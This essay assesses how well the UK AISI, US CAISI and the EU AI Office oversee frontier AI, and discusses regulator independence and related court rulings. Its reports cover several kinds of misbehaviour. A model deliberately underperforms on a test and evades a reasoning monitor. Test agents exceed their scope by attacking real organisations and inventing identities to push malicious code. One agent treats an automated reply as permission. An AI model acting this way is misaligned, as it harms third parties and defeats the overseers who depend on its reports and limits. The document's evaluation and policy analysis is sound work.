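Arguments about strong mandates, weak regulators and pauses all rest on assumptions about how capable officials are. By late 2026 three public bodies had worked on frontier AI long enough for outsiders to judge them. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States are testing institutes, while the EU AI Office is a regulator with legal powers. Each can be judged by the same four questions: what can it see, what has it found, who acted on the findings, and what action could it have compelled?

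### AISI's resources and access

Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, is evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, which sceptics doubt. By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before release, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff, according to its own updates. It now has over 100. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg opinion column in Mint, which puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million.

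AISI has more access to models than an ordinary customer. It often gets a model before the public does, and as a "trusted testing partner" it can switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, which lets it measure the model's maximum capability (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). It has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. No law requires these companies to take part.

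OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, shows the limits of this arrangement. AISI had studied how far people could supervise Astra by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Astra followed instructions about what that reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Without writing down any working, Astra could also solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for Sol, although some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Both abilities make it easier for a model to do something harmful without leaving a written trace.

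AISI could not establish whether Astra evades its monitors. It had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent over many steps. Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from its long simulated cyberattacks. AISI could only record the problem, whereas an inspector with a legal right of access could have demanded the missing data and more time.

Even with better access, testers might miss a model that deliberately does badly. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms on its own. But if OpenAI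 can't reliably detect deliberate underperformance, an outside institute with less access has little chance of doing so.

### Breaking into simulated companies

AISI's early hacking tests were puzzles that each tested a single skill. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, which left little room to measure further improvement.

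AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a harder test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, the network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

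The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (thezvi, 2026). No model had solved Cooling Tower before. Anthropic hadn't announced a new model, so a regulator that tested each product only once, at release, could have missed the change.

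AISI built a network called Zero Energy in response to criticism that its targets were too easy to break into, and expected it to withstand AI models beyond 2026. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI didn't plant a route for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they still got in. A typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

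The table's last column gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of success rates consistent with each result if the attempts were independent.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks | Success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
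| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

With only ten attempts, the two ranges for Mythos Preview overlap so much that chance could explain the rise from three to six. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. The Zero Energy result is much harder to explain by chance, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test has other weaknesses. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended. No human or AI security team was watching. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the network, unlike those of most real companies, used no cloud services. But the test may also have understated the models' abilities in some ways, since a bigger budget or a human partner might have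 made them more effective. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

### The accident of July 2026

AISI also caused a serious incident. In late July it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

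In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

The 21% is not a reliable measure of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from one agent's long effort. AISI also can't say when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world.

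Some of the blame belongs to the institute. It gave the agents open internet access, and nobody monitored the evaluation as it ran. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete by the permitted means. OpenAI has said that the instructions specified which networks were in scope and listed several systems that were out of scope, but AISI concedes that it hadn't expressly told the agents not to use their internet access in this way or to leave real people alone. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, a post on his software blog, wrote that a government institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

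AISI responded better than it had prepared. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's own security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI published its findings on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported them that day alongside other cases from independent testers. AISI promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

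Its researchers also learned from such incidents how to look for the same behaviour safely. In the September test of GPT-6 Astra, they also simulated everything beyond the exercise. Astra invented identities and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, much as an agent had done for real in July. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in the same test. Unlike its predecessors, Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reported that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Companies that rely on their agents to ask before doing anything drastic should find this more useful than the headline rate.

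### What companies and ministers did with AISI's findings

Findings about flaws in a model's safeguards are the easiest to trace to a change in the product. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on such flaws for some time, and both companies described the work in September 2025. Anthropic reported that testers from AISI and CAISI had found a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, which its filters failed to detect. The company said it redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The evidence for this change is Anthropic's own account.

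The findings about hacking are harder to connect to anything a company did. Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. AISI had early access, so its private advice may have influenced that decision, but no public record shows that it did. OpenAI knew about the simulated supply-chain attacks before it released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public record that it changed anything because of them.

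AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The prime minister had seen the findings in advance, and the day before publication he said it was time to draw a clear line so that people keep control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. That is probably true, but the company had chosen those safeguards and could change them.

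Besides its advice on legacy systems, the NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to make sure they could isolate a compromised system (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026). The advice is sensible, and the NCSC's deputy technology chief admitted that none of it was new. It also left the burden of defence with the organisations that might be attacked rather than the company whose AI could break into their systems.

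People in government do listen to AISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and an interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These links help its findings reach ministers, but ministers have no power of their own to order a developer to respond.

### CAISI's money and output

CAISI has skilled staff but very little money. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and many observers think its technical talent is among the strongest in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In 2026 CAISI had about a sixth of AISI's funding and less than a third of its staff.

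Published comparisons of the two budgets differ because they count different things. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the year, the figure in the Mint column. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is about six times CAISI's budget with the loan included and more than eight times without it. Comparing $10 million with the £240 million the British government gave AISI in 2025 would be misleading, because that sum would pay for more than three and a half years at AISI's present rate.

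| Possible yearly funding for CAISI | Where the figure comes from | AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The appropriation for 2026 | 8.8 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 5.9 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House | 4.4 |
| $84 million | A proposal that thezvi mentions | 1.0 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act, a draft not yet introduced | 0.9 |

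A procedural rule limits the House bill to $20 million. A bill may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, so lawmakers who wanted to add more had to drop their amendments.

CAISI has published little. In 2024, under its earlier name, it worked with AISI to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments. The next month, the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

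The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and its sister model, Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. That is a poor showing for the American institute, but CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the documents omit. Companies choose what to include, and some of what CAISI learns may be classified. CAISI can find flaws. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had discovered two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

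Thezvi blames underfunding for Washington's surprise at Mythos. More money would help CAISI test more models, but officials and companies could still ignore the results. For example, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, with little effect on the decision.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can give a frontier developer an order. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

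It can now demand documents and other information from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict sales of the model in the EU or order the company to withdraw it.

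A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

These powers have limits. A company doesn't need the Office's permission to release a model, and a sales ban in Europe doesn't stop the company from training the model in California. The Office also has fewer specialists than its size suggests. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff in five units when it set up the Office in 2024, but only one unit was for AI safety, and the others had jobs such as promoting innovation. AISI probably has several times as many people doing technical work on frontier models as the Office does.

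The Office's best-documented success so far is receiving OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by the research institute LawAI, describes the report but no compulsory evaluation, sales restriction or fine that followed. That is a weak basis for judging the Office, since it gained the means to enforce the law about three weeks after the attack. It may also have used its softer powers without announcing it.

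LawAI argues that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach at all. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. But legislators had written the definition of that term for finished AI systems, before they added rules for the underlying models, and they never adapted it. An incident counts as serious if it leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
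- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face incident could plausibly count only as harm to property, and lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects. About 1,200 agents took part and about 700 joined the attack, but they damaged no physical objects.

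The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. Neither document binds companies or courts, though the Commission says it will enforce the law based on its guidelines.

A second gap concerns models that a company keeps to itself, because the Act applies to models on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model that the company didn't intend to release was mainly responsible for the July incident. The incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. LawAI thinks Sol's part probably triggered the duty, and that the internal model could not have done so alone. If only the internal model had been involved, the Office might have learned about the breach from the news.

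Other incidents suggest that companies read the duty narrowly. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the Office. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian government health portal, and the company hasn't said whether it reported the break-in. California's law has a similar weakness, because three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report count only if physical harm has already happened.

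The EU could fix much of this with better drafting. LawAI suggests clearer guidelines that cover attacks by a model and some near misses. It also suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report, as in aviation. Until the EU makes such changes, the most powerful of the three bodies relies partly on developers' reports to know when to use its powers.

### Competence, access and the evidence of less harm

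On competence alone, the sceptics have the weaker case. Within three years Britain built an institute, AISI, that designs difficult experiments, finds faults in models from the richest AI companies and reports its own mistakes. CAISI has found real flaws with a fraction of the money. The remaining technical problem is that results go out of date quickly. AISI reported in December 2025 that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, its own test agents tried to deceive a stranger into approving malicious code.

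A new institute can also make serious errors. AISI's faulty prompts in July and its misconfigured network in December were ordinary engineering mistakes, but they happened while it was handling some of the most capable hacking tools. A licensing agency would need to be at least as careful, because a company that lost a sale over a badly designed test would take the agency to court.

A testing institute can lose access to models more easily than it can lose its expertise. The White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which would have ended the institute's early access to them. Other governments may find access even harder to get. In May 2026, Germany was setting up its own institute and demanding access to Mythos. Thezvi believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic was willing to grant it and that the US government was refusing.

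Governments seem to find it easier to create an office than to give it the means to check anything. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, compares 24 countries. Most countries did fairly well on laws and institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The comparison relies on public information and measures whether arrangements exist, so it can't show whether they work.

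There is still no evidence that any of these bodies has reduced harm. The British government's best figure is for how long AISI's experts took to find universal jailbreaks. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British technology ministry, DSIT. Safeguards have improved, and AISI may deserve part of the credit, but the companies had their own reasons to improve them, so the figure doesn't establish how much was due to the institute. AISI could also still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and several hours of work wouldn't deter a determined criminal.

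Tests before release also miss harm that appears only when people use a model. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, it was supposed to make a routine repair but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours.

AISI could begin to fill the gap by publishing when it told the company about each flaw, when the company fixed it and whether the fix passed a second test. Outsiders can't compile this list because AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Even a good record of repairs would show only that models have fewer known flaws. To show that fewer people were harmed, researchers would need to compare real incidents involving models that government testers had examined with those involving similar models they hadn't examined. Companies hold most of that data, and no testing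 institute in Britain or the United States can force them to share it.

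## Whether a regulator can be kept independent

Skilled testers do the public little good if someone can fire them for an unwelcome result or stop them from reporting it. That pressure may come from a company or a politician, and a rule that protects against one may not protect against the other.

### What independence consists of

With a fixed term, the head of an agency doesn't have to win favour each time the government changes. On a commission, terms can also be staggered so that no president fills every seat at once. But a fixed term gives little protection unless the head can be removed only for cause, such as neglect or misconduct, and not for making an unpopular decision.

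An agency also needs money that politicians can't easily cut, because a government that can't dismiss an official can still underfund the office. Fees from industry solve this problem but make the agency financially dependent on the companies it regulates, as they have at the FDA.

If an agency is free to publish its findings, a minister cannot suppress them. This freedom also strengthens the agency's other protections, because people will not defend it over a finding they have not heard about.

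Conflict-of-interest rules for staff protect a regulator from companies more than from politicians. An examiner who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to treat it leniently this year. Governments can make officials wait before joining a company they regulated, require them to sell their shares, and keep them off cases that involve a former employer. Strict rules rule out more of the qualified candidates in AI than in most industries, because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

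### CAISI in 2026

At the start of 2026, CAISI had almost none of these protections. No statute sets out its duties, according to Transformer, so the administration could change them without asking Congress.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. A government may reasonably worry about a director who has just left a company he will have to test, but the White House could have kept Burns out of Anthropic's cases, and CAISI's head of AI safety had come from OpenAI.

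In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. The testing seems to have continued, but the public could no longer go there to read what the companies had agreed to.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Its joint study with AISI in July was about a Chinese model, so it is little evidence that CAISI could still publish unfavorable findings about an American company. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt.

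Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, also became CAISI's acting director. In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump started calling AI "super intelligence".

By November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), CAISI officials had recently started reporting informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

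Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because being further away had not helped CAISI. Its tests seem to have had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Transformer found that the outcome depended on a contest between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders.

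Still, the center had gained nothing visible from moving closer to the White House. By November it had no permanent director and no larger budget, and it had not resumed publishing. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders also can't compare what the testers found with what the White House was told. A formal duty to brief the president, with a written copy for Congress, would give CAISI the same access and leave a record.

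### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House Accord

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has even less independence than CAISI. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was once a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The president can overrule or dissolve it at any time.

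That is normal for a group that advises on policy. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science and technology advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. It would be more worrying if the force also checked whether companies behave. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael presents safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion.

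Someone has to check whether AI companies keep their promises. Under the White House Accord of 29 September, leading AI companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. They also agreed to make sure their tools don't hack into other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. The auditors' test is also rather weak, since a system can do what its designers intended and still be dangerous.

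The auditors are the obvious people to check compliance, but they work for the companies. CAISI has the skills to check, but it has no duty to do so and isn't currently free to publish what it finds. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggests that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results and pursue enforcement. He didn't say which officials would do this or under what law.

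The FTC has the best legal tool for enforcing parts of a voluntary accord, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has done with privacy policies, and sue the company. But outsiders need to know what the companies promised, and the government hasn't always published such documents. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and still hadn't released it by 10 September. The FTC's members also now depend on the president for their jobs, because of a court case about the agency.

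### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. By law, a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or abuse of office. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the courts had to decide whether the Constitution lets Congress restrict a president's power to dismiss such officials.

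In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. It reasoned that the FTC did work like that of a legislature or a court and held no executive power. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the same agency and the same statutory wording. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues in federal court, and that the Constitution gives that power to the president.

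A commission that licensed frontier AI would probably do all three as well. Congress could still give its members fixed terms, but the president could end any term early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the usual model for such a body, is among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026).

Suppose Congress creates a five-member AI commission with seven-year terms, one of which ends about every 17 months. Under the old law, a new president who relied on terms expiring would have needed roughly three to four years to choose a majority. Now the president can act on the first day. If the commission refuses a licence by three votes to two, he can fire two of the three and win the next vote by two to one. He doesn't need replacements, which the Senate would have to approve. Congress could require four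 members for a valid decision, but a president could then fire two and freeze all licensing, which would stop every new release.

Congress might not have wanted to give a president that power, but in earlier cases the Court removed an agency's job protections and left its other powers intact. Legislators who trust only an independent commission should therefore write into the statute that its licensing power ends if a court strikes down its independence. Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned in a separate opinion that a president will tend to veto any bill that takes such authority back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to recover a power it gave away by a simple majority.

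Gorsuch also worried about a president who controls many agencies at once. A company that survives one investigation may next face a hostile rule from another agency and a prosecution by a third. An AI developer would be especially exposed, because it might need a licence for its model, permission to export it and government contracts, all from officials the president can fire.

Some testers might still keep their protection. The majority left open the possibility of protecting bodies that exercise no executive power, and cited an earlier case that described investigating and informing as helping Congress legislate. A testing institute that examined models with the companies' consent and reported to Congress might qualify. An institute that could compel a company to hand over a model probably wouldn't, because the majority counted acting "against private parties" as executive power. US law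 therefore makes it harder to protect officials who can stop a danger than those who can only report it.

Anthropic's draft bill leaves the final decision to a federal judge, whom no president can dismiss. A judge could protect a company that the government wants to block unfairly. But if the government ignores a dangerous model because it favors the developer, nobody brings a case, so the judge cannot intervene.

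### Answerable to voters or safe from politicians

Roberts based his argument on accountability. If one president is responsible for everyone who carries out the law, voters know whom to blame and remove. He added that officials outside the president's control are still subject to politics, because they often become more dependent on Congress. His argument is a serious objection to an AI commission that nobody could remove, since the commission could hold enormous power without ever facing an election.

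Gorsuch pointed out that William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, seems to have got the job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party. His ties to timber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed may also have helped. A rule that protects officials from a president can therefore also protect an official who is close to industry.

Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that some decisions, including those about nuclear energy, should depend on expertise and not on "who is disfavored or owed a favor by those in office". She thought the Court should have left the choice to Congress and the president, because Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887 and presidents of both parties had signed the laws.

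For AI, the strength of the majority's argument depends on how well informed the public is. Voters can't blame a president for releasing a dangerous model if the test results are secret, and CAISI has published no assessment of an American model since June. A president in a final term also won't face the voters again. At-will removal therefore makes the freedom to publish more valuable. The staff who write the reports may also have less job security than before. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was broad enough to raise doubts about civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

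The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while she fights her dismissal. The majority relied partly on a long tradition of keeping monetary policy away from presidents, but the Court has not finally settled whether the Fed's protections are constitutional. According to Talking Points Memo, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the two rulings were in "serious tension" and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception. An AI commission would have trouble claiming the same exception because it would have no history to rely on.

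### Why central banks are an imperfect model

Governments sometimes give up control because they don't trust their own future behaviour. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in 1977, and in 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to inflation in a simple model. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms tend to hire more workers for a while. A government is therefore tempted to let inflation rise before an election, but people learn to expect this.

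Suppose inflation of x% does x²/2 units of harm, and each percentage point above what people expected brings 4 units of benefit. If people expect no inflation, the government does best to choose 4%, which brings 16 units of benefit and 8 of harm. Next time people expect 4%, so inflation of 4% brings no benefit and still does 8 units of harm. Returning to zero would do 16 units of harm, because inflation would be four points lower than expected and firms would cut jobs. So the government keeps inflation at 4%, although everyone would be better off if people expected zero and got it. A central banker who ignores the gains from surprise, and whom ministers can't dismiss, can promise zero inflation and keep that promise.

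The evidence broadly supports this theory. In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no clear effect on growth. Adam Posen objected that a strong lobby against inflation may produce both an independent central bank and low inflation, so the law making the bank independent may lower inflation less than it seems to.

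Legal independence also matters less where politicians ignore the law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that central banks' legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation more closely tracked how often governments replaced the central bank governor. In Turkey, President Erdoğan removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. CAISI would do badly on the same measure, with three successive heads between April and the end of the summer.

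Governments face the same kind of temptation with AI. A government may promise that no company will release a dangerous model, then want to make an exception when a friendly company has such a model ready and a foreign rival is close behind. Companies that expect exceptions will spend less on safety. An official who can't grant exceptions, or can't be punished for refusing them, would make the promise more believable.

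AI safety has no target as clear as the one for inflation. The British government tells the Bank of England to aim for 2%, and the Bank chooses the interest rate. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and if it misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. A safety agency's worst failures would be rare, so years of success might be luck. If it approved 20 models and none caused a disaster, the record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a 14% chance of disaster from each approval.

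An interest rate also applies to the whole economy, while a refused licence affects one company, which gives that company a strong reason to lobby and the official more room for favouritism. Economists mostly agree that low inflation is good, but people disagree about how much risk to accept from AI in exchange for new medicines or a military advantage, and experts have no special authority to settle that disagreement.

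The comparison supports a narrower kind of independence for AI. Elected politicians could decide how much risk to accept and answer for it, while protected testers measure what a model can do and publish the result. National statistics offices work roughly this way, but they are not safe from political interference either. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

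### A British ministry and the European Commission

Neither AISI nor the EU AI Office has the legal protection that a central bank has. The table compares them with CAISI and the Federal Reserve.

| Protection | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for its leaders | None | None in statute | None in statute | 14 years for governors |
| Limits on dismissal | Few for the director | Civil service rules | EU staff rules | Only for cause, though courts may revisit this |
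| Source of money | Mostly a yearly grant from Congress | The ministry | The Commission | Its own income |
| Freedom to publish | Halted for its own assessments in June 2026 | Publishes often, but ministers could stop it | Subject to the Commission | Decides for itself |

Formally, AISI is hardly more independent than CAISI. It is part of a ministry that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus towards crime and national security. Yet it has kept publishing, including about its own accident in July 2026.

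The difference seems to come from custom and from what each government wants. British civil servants normally keep their jobs when ministers change, and ministers have so far found a respected institute useful. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so the institute has the closeness to power that CAISI's defenders hope for, and it also publishes results. A future government could end that arrangement without passing a law, and the institute has not yet had to publish anything that would seriously embarrass ministers.

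The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which EU treaties forbid to take instructions from national governments, so neither France nor Germany can order the Office to spare a local company. But the Office isn't independent of the Commission itself, which also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed an antitrust fine on Google for several days because its trade commissioner feared American retaliation. It then imposed the fine. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could meet the same objection, and the staff who had investigated the company wouldn't make the final decision.

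### Evaluators whom the companies choose

After the summer's accidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators don't answer to ministers, and they may see training runs that no government tester can reach. But they have little protection from the companies, which can limit their access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press notes. Evaluators who want to be invited back may feel pressure to please a company even if it never threatens them.

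Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank supervisors are public employees, and a bank can't legally refuse or remove them. Even they can come under pressure to be lenient. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner who worked inside Goldman Sachs. She claimed it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

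An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, gives better evidence about who should choose the auditor. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

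AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let a public body assign the evaluators. The results would be harder to recheck than a chimney measurement, because two teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model was hiding its abilities. Few people are also qualified to do the evaluations, so the same ones would keep returning to the same companies.

The draft Great American AI Act would make oversight of frontier companies partly independent. As Transformer describes it, these companies would need an auditor licensed by CAISI, so they could no longer hire any auditor they liked, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would move CAISI out of its parent institute but keep it in the Commerce Department, whose main task is to promote economic growth. The president could still replace the person who decides which auditors get a licence.

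## What happened when officials decided which AI models could be released

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department kept two of Anthropic's newest models from customers for more than two weeks, although no American law required companies to get models approved. This was the closest the United States had come to licensing frontier AI, and the president could have dismissed any of the officials involved. Two other cases help in judging this one. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and courts have examined the Pentagon's reasons. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023.

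### The voluntary review

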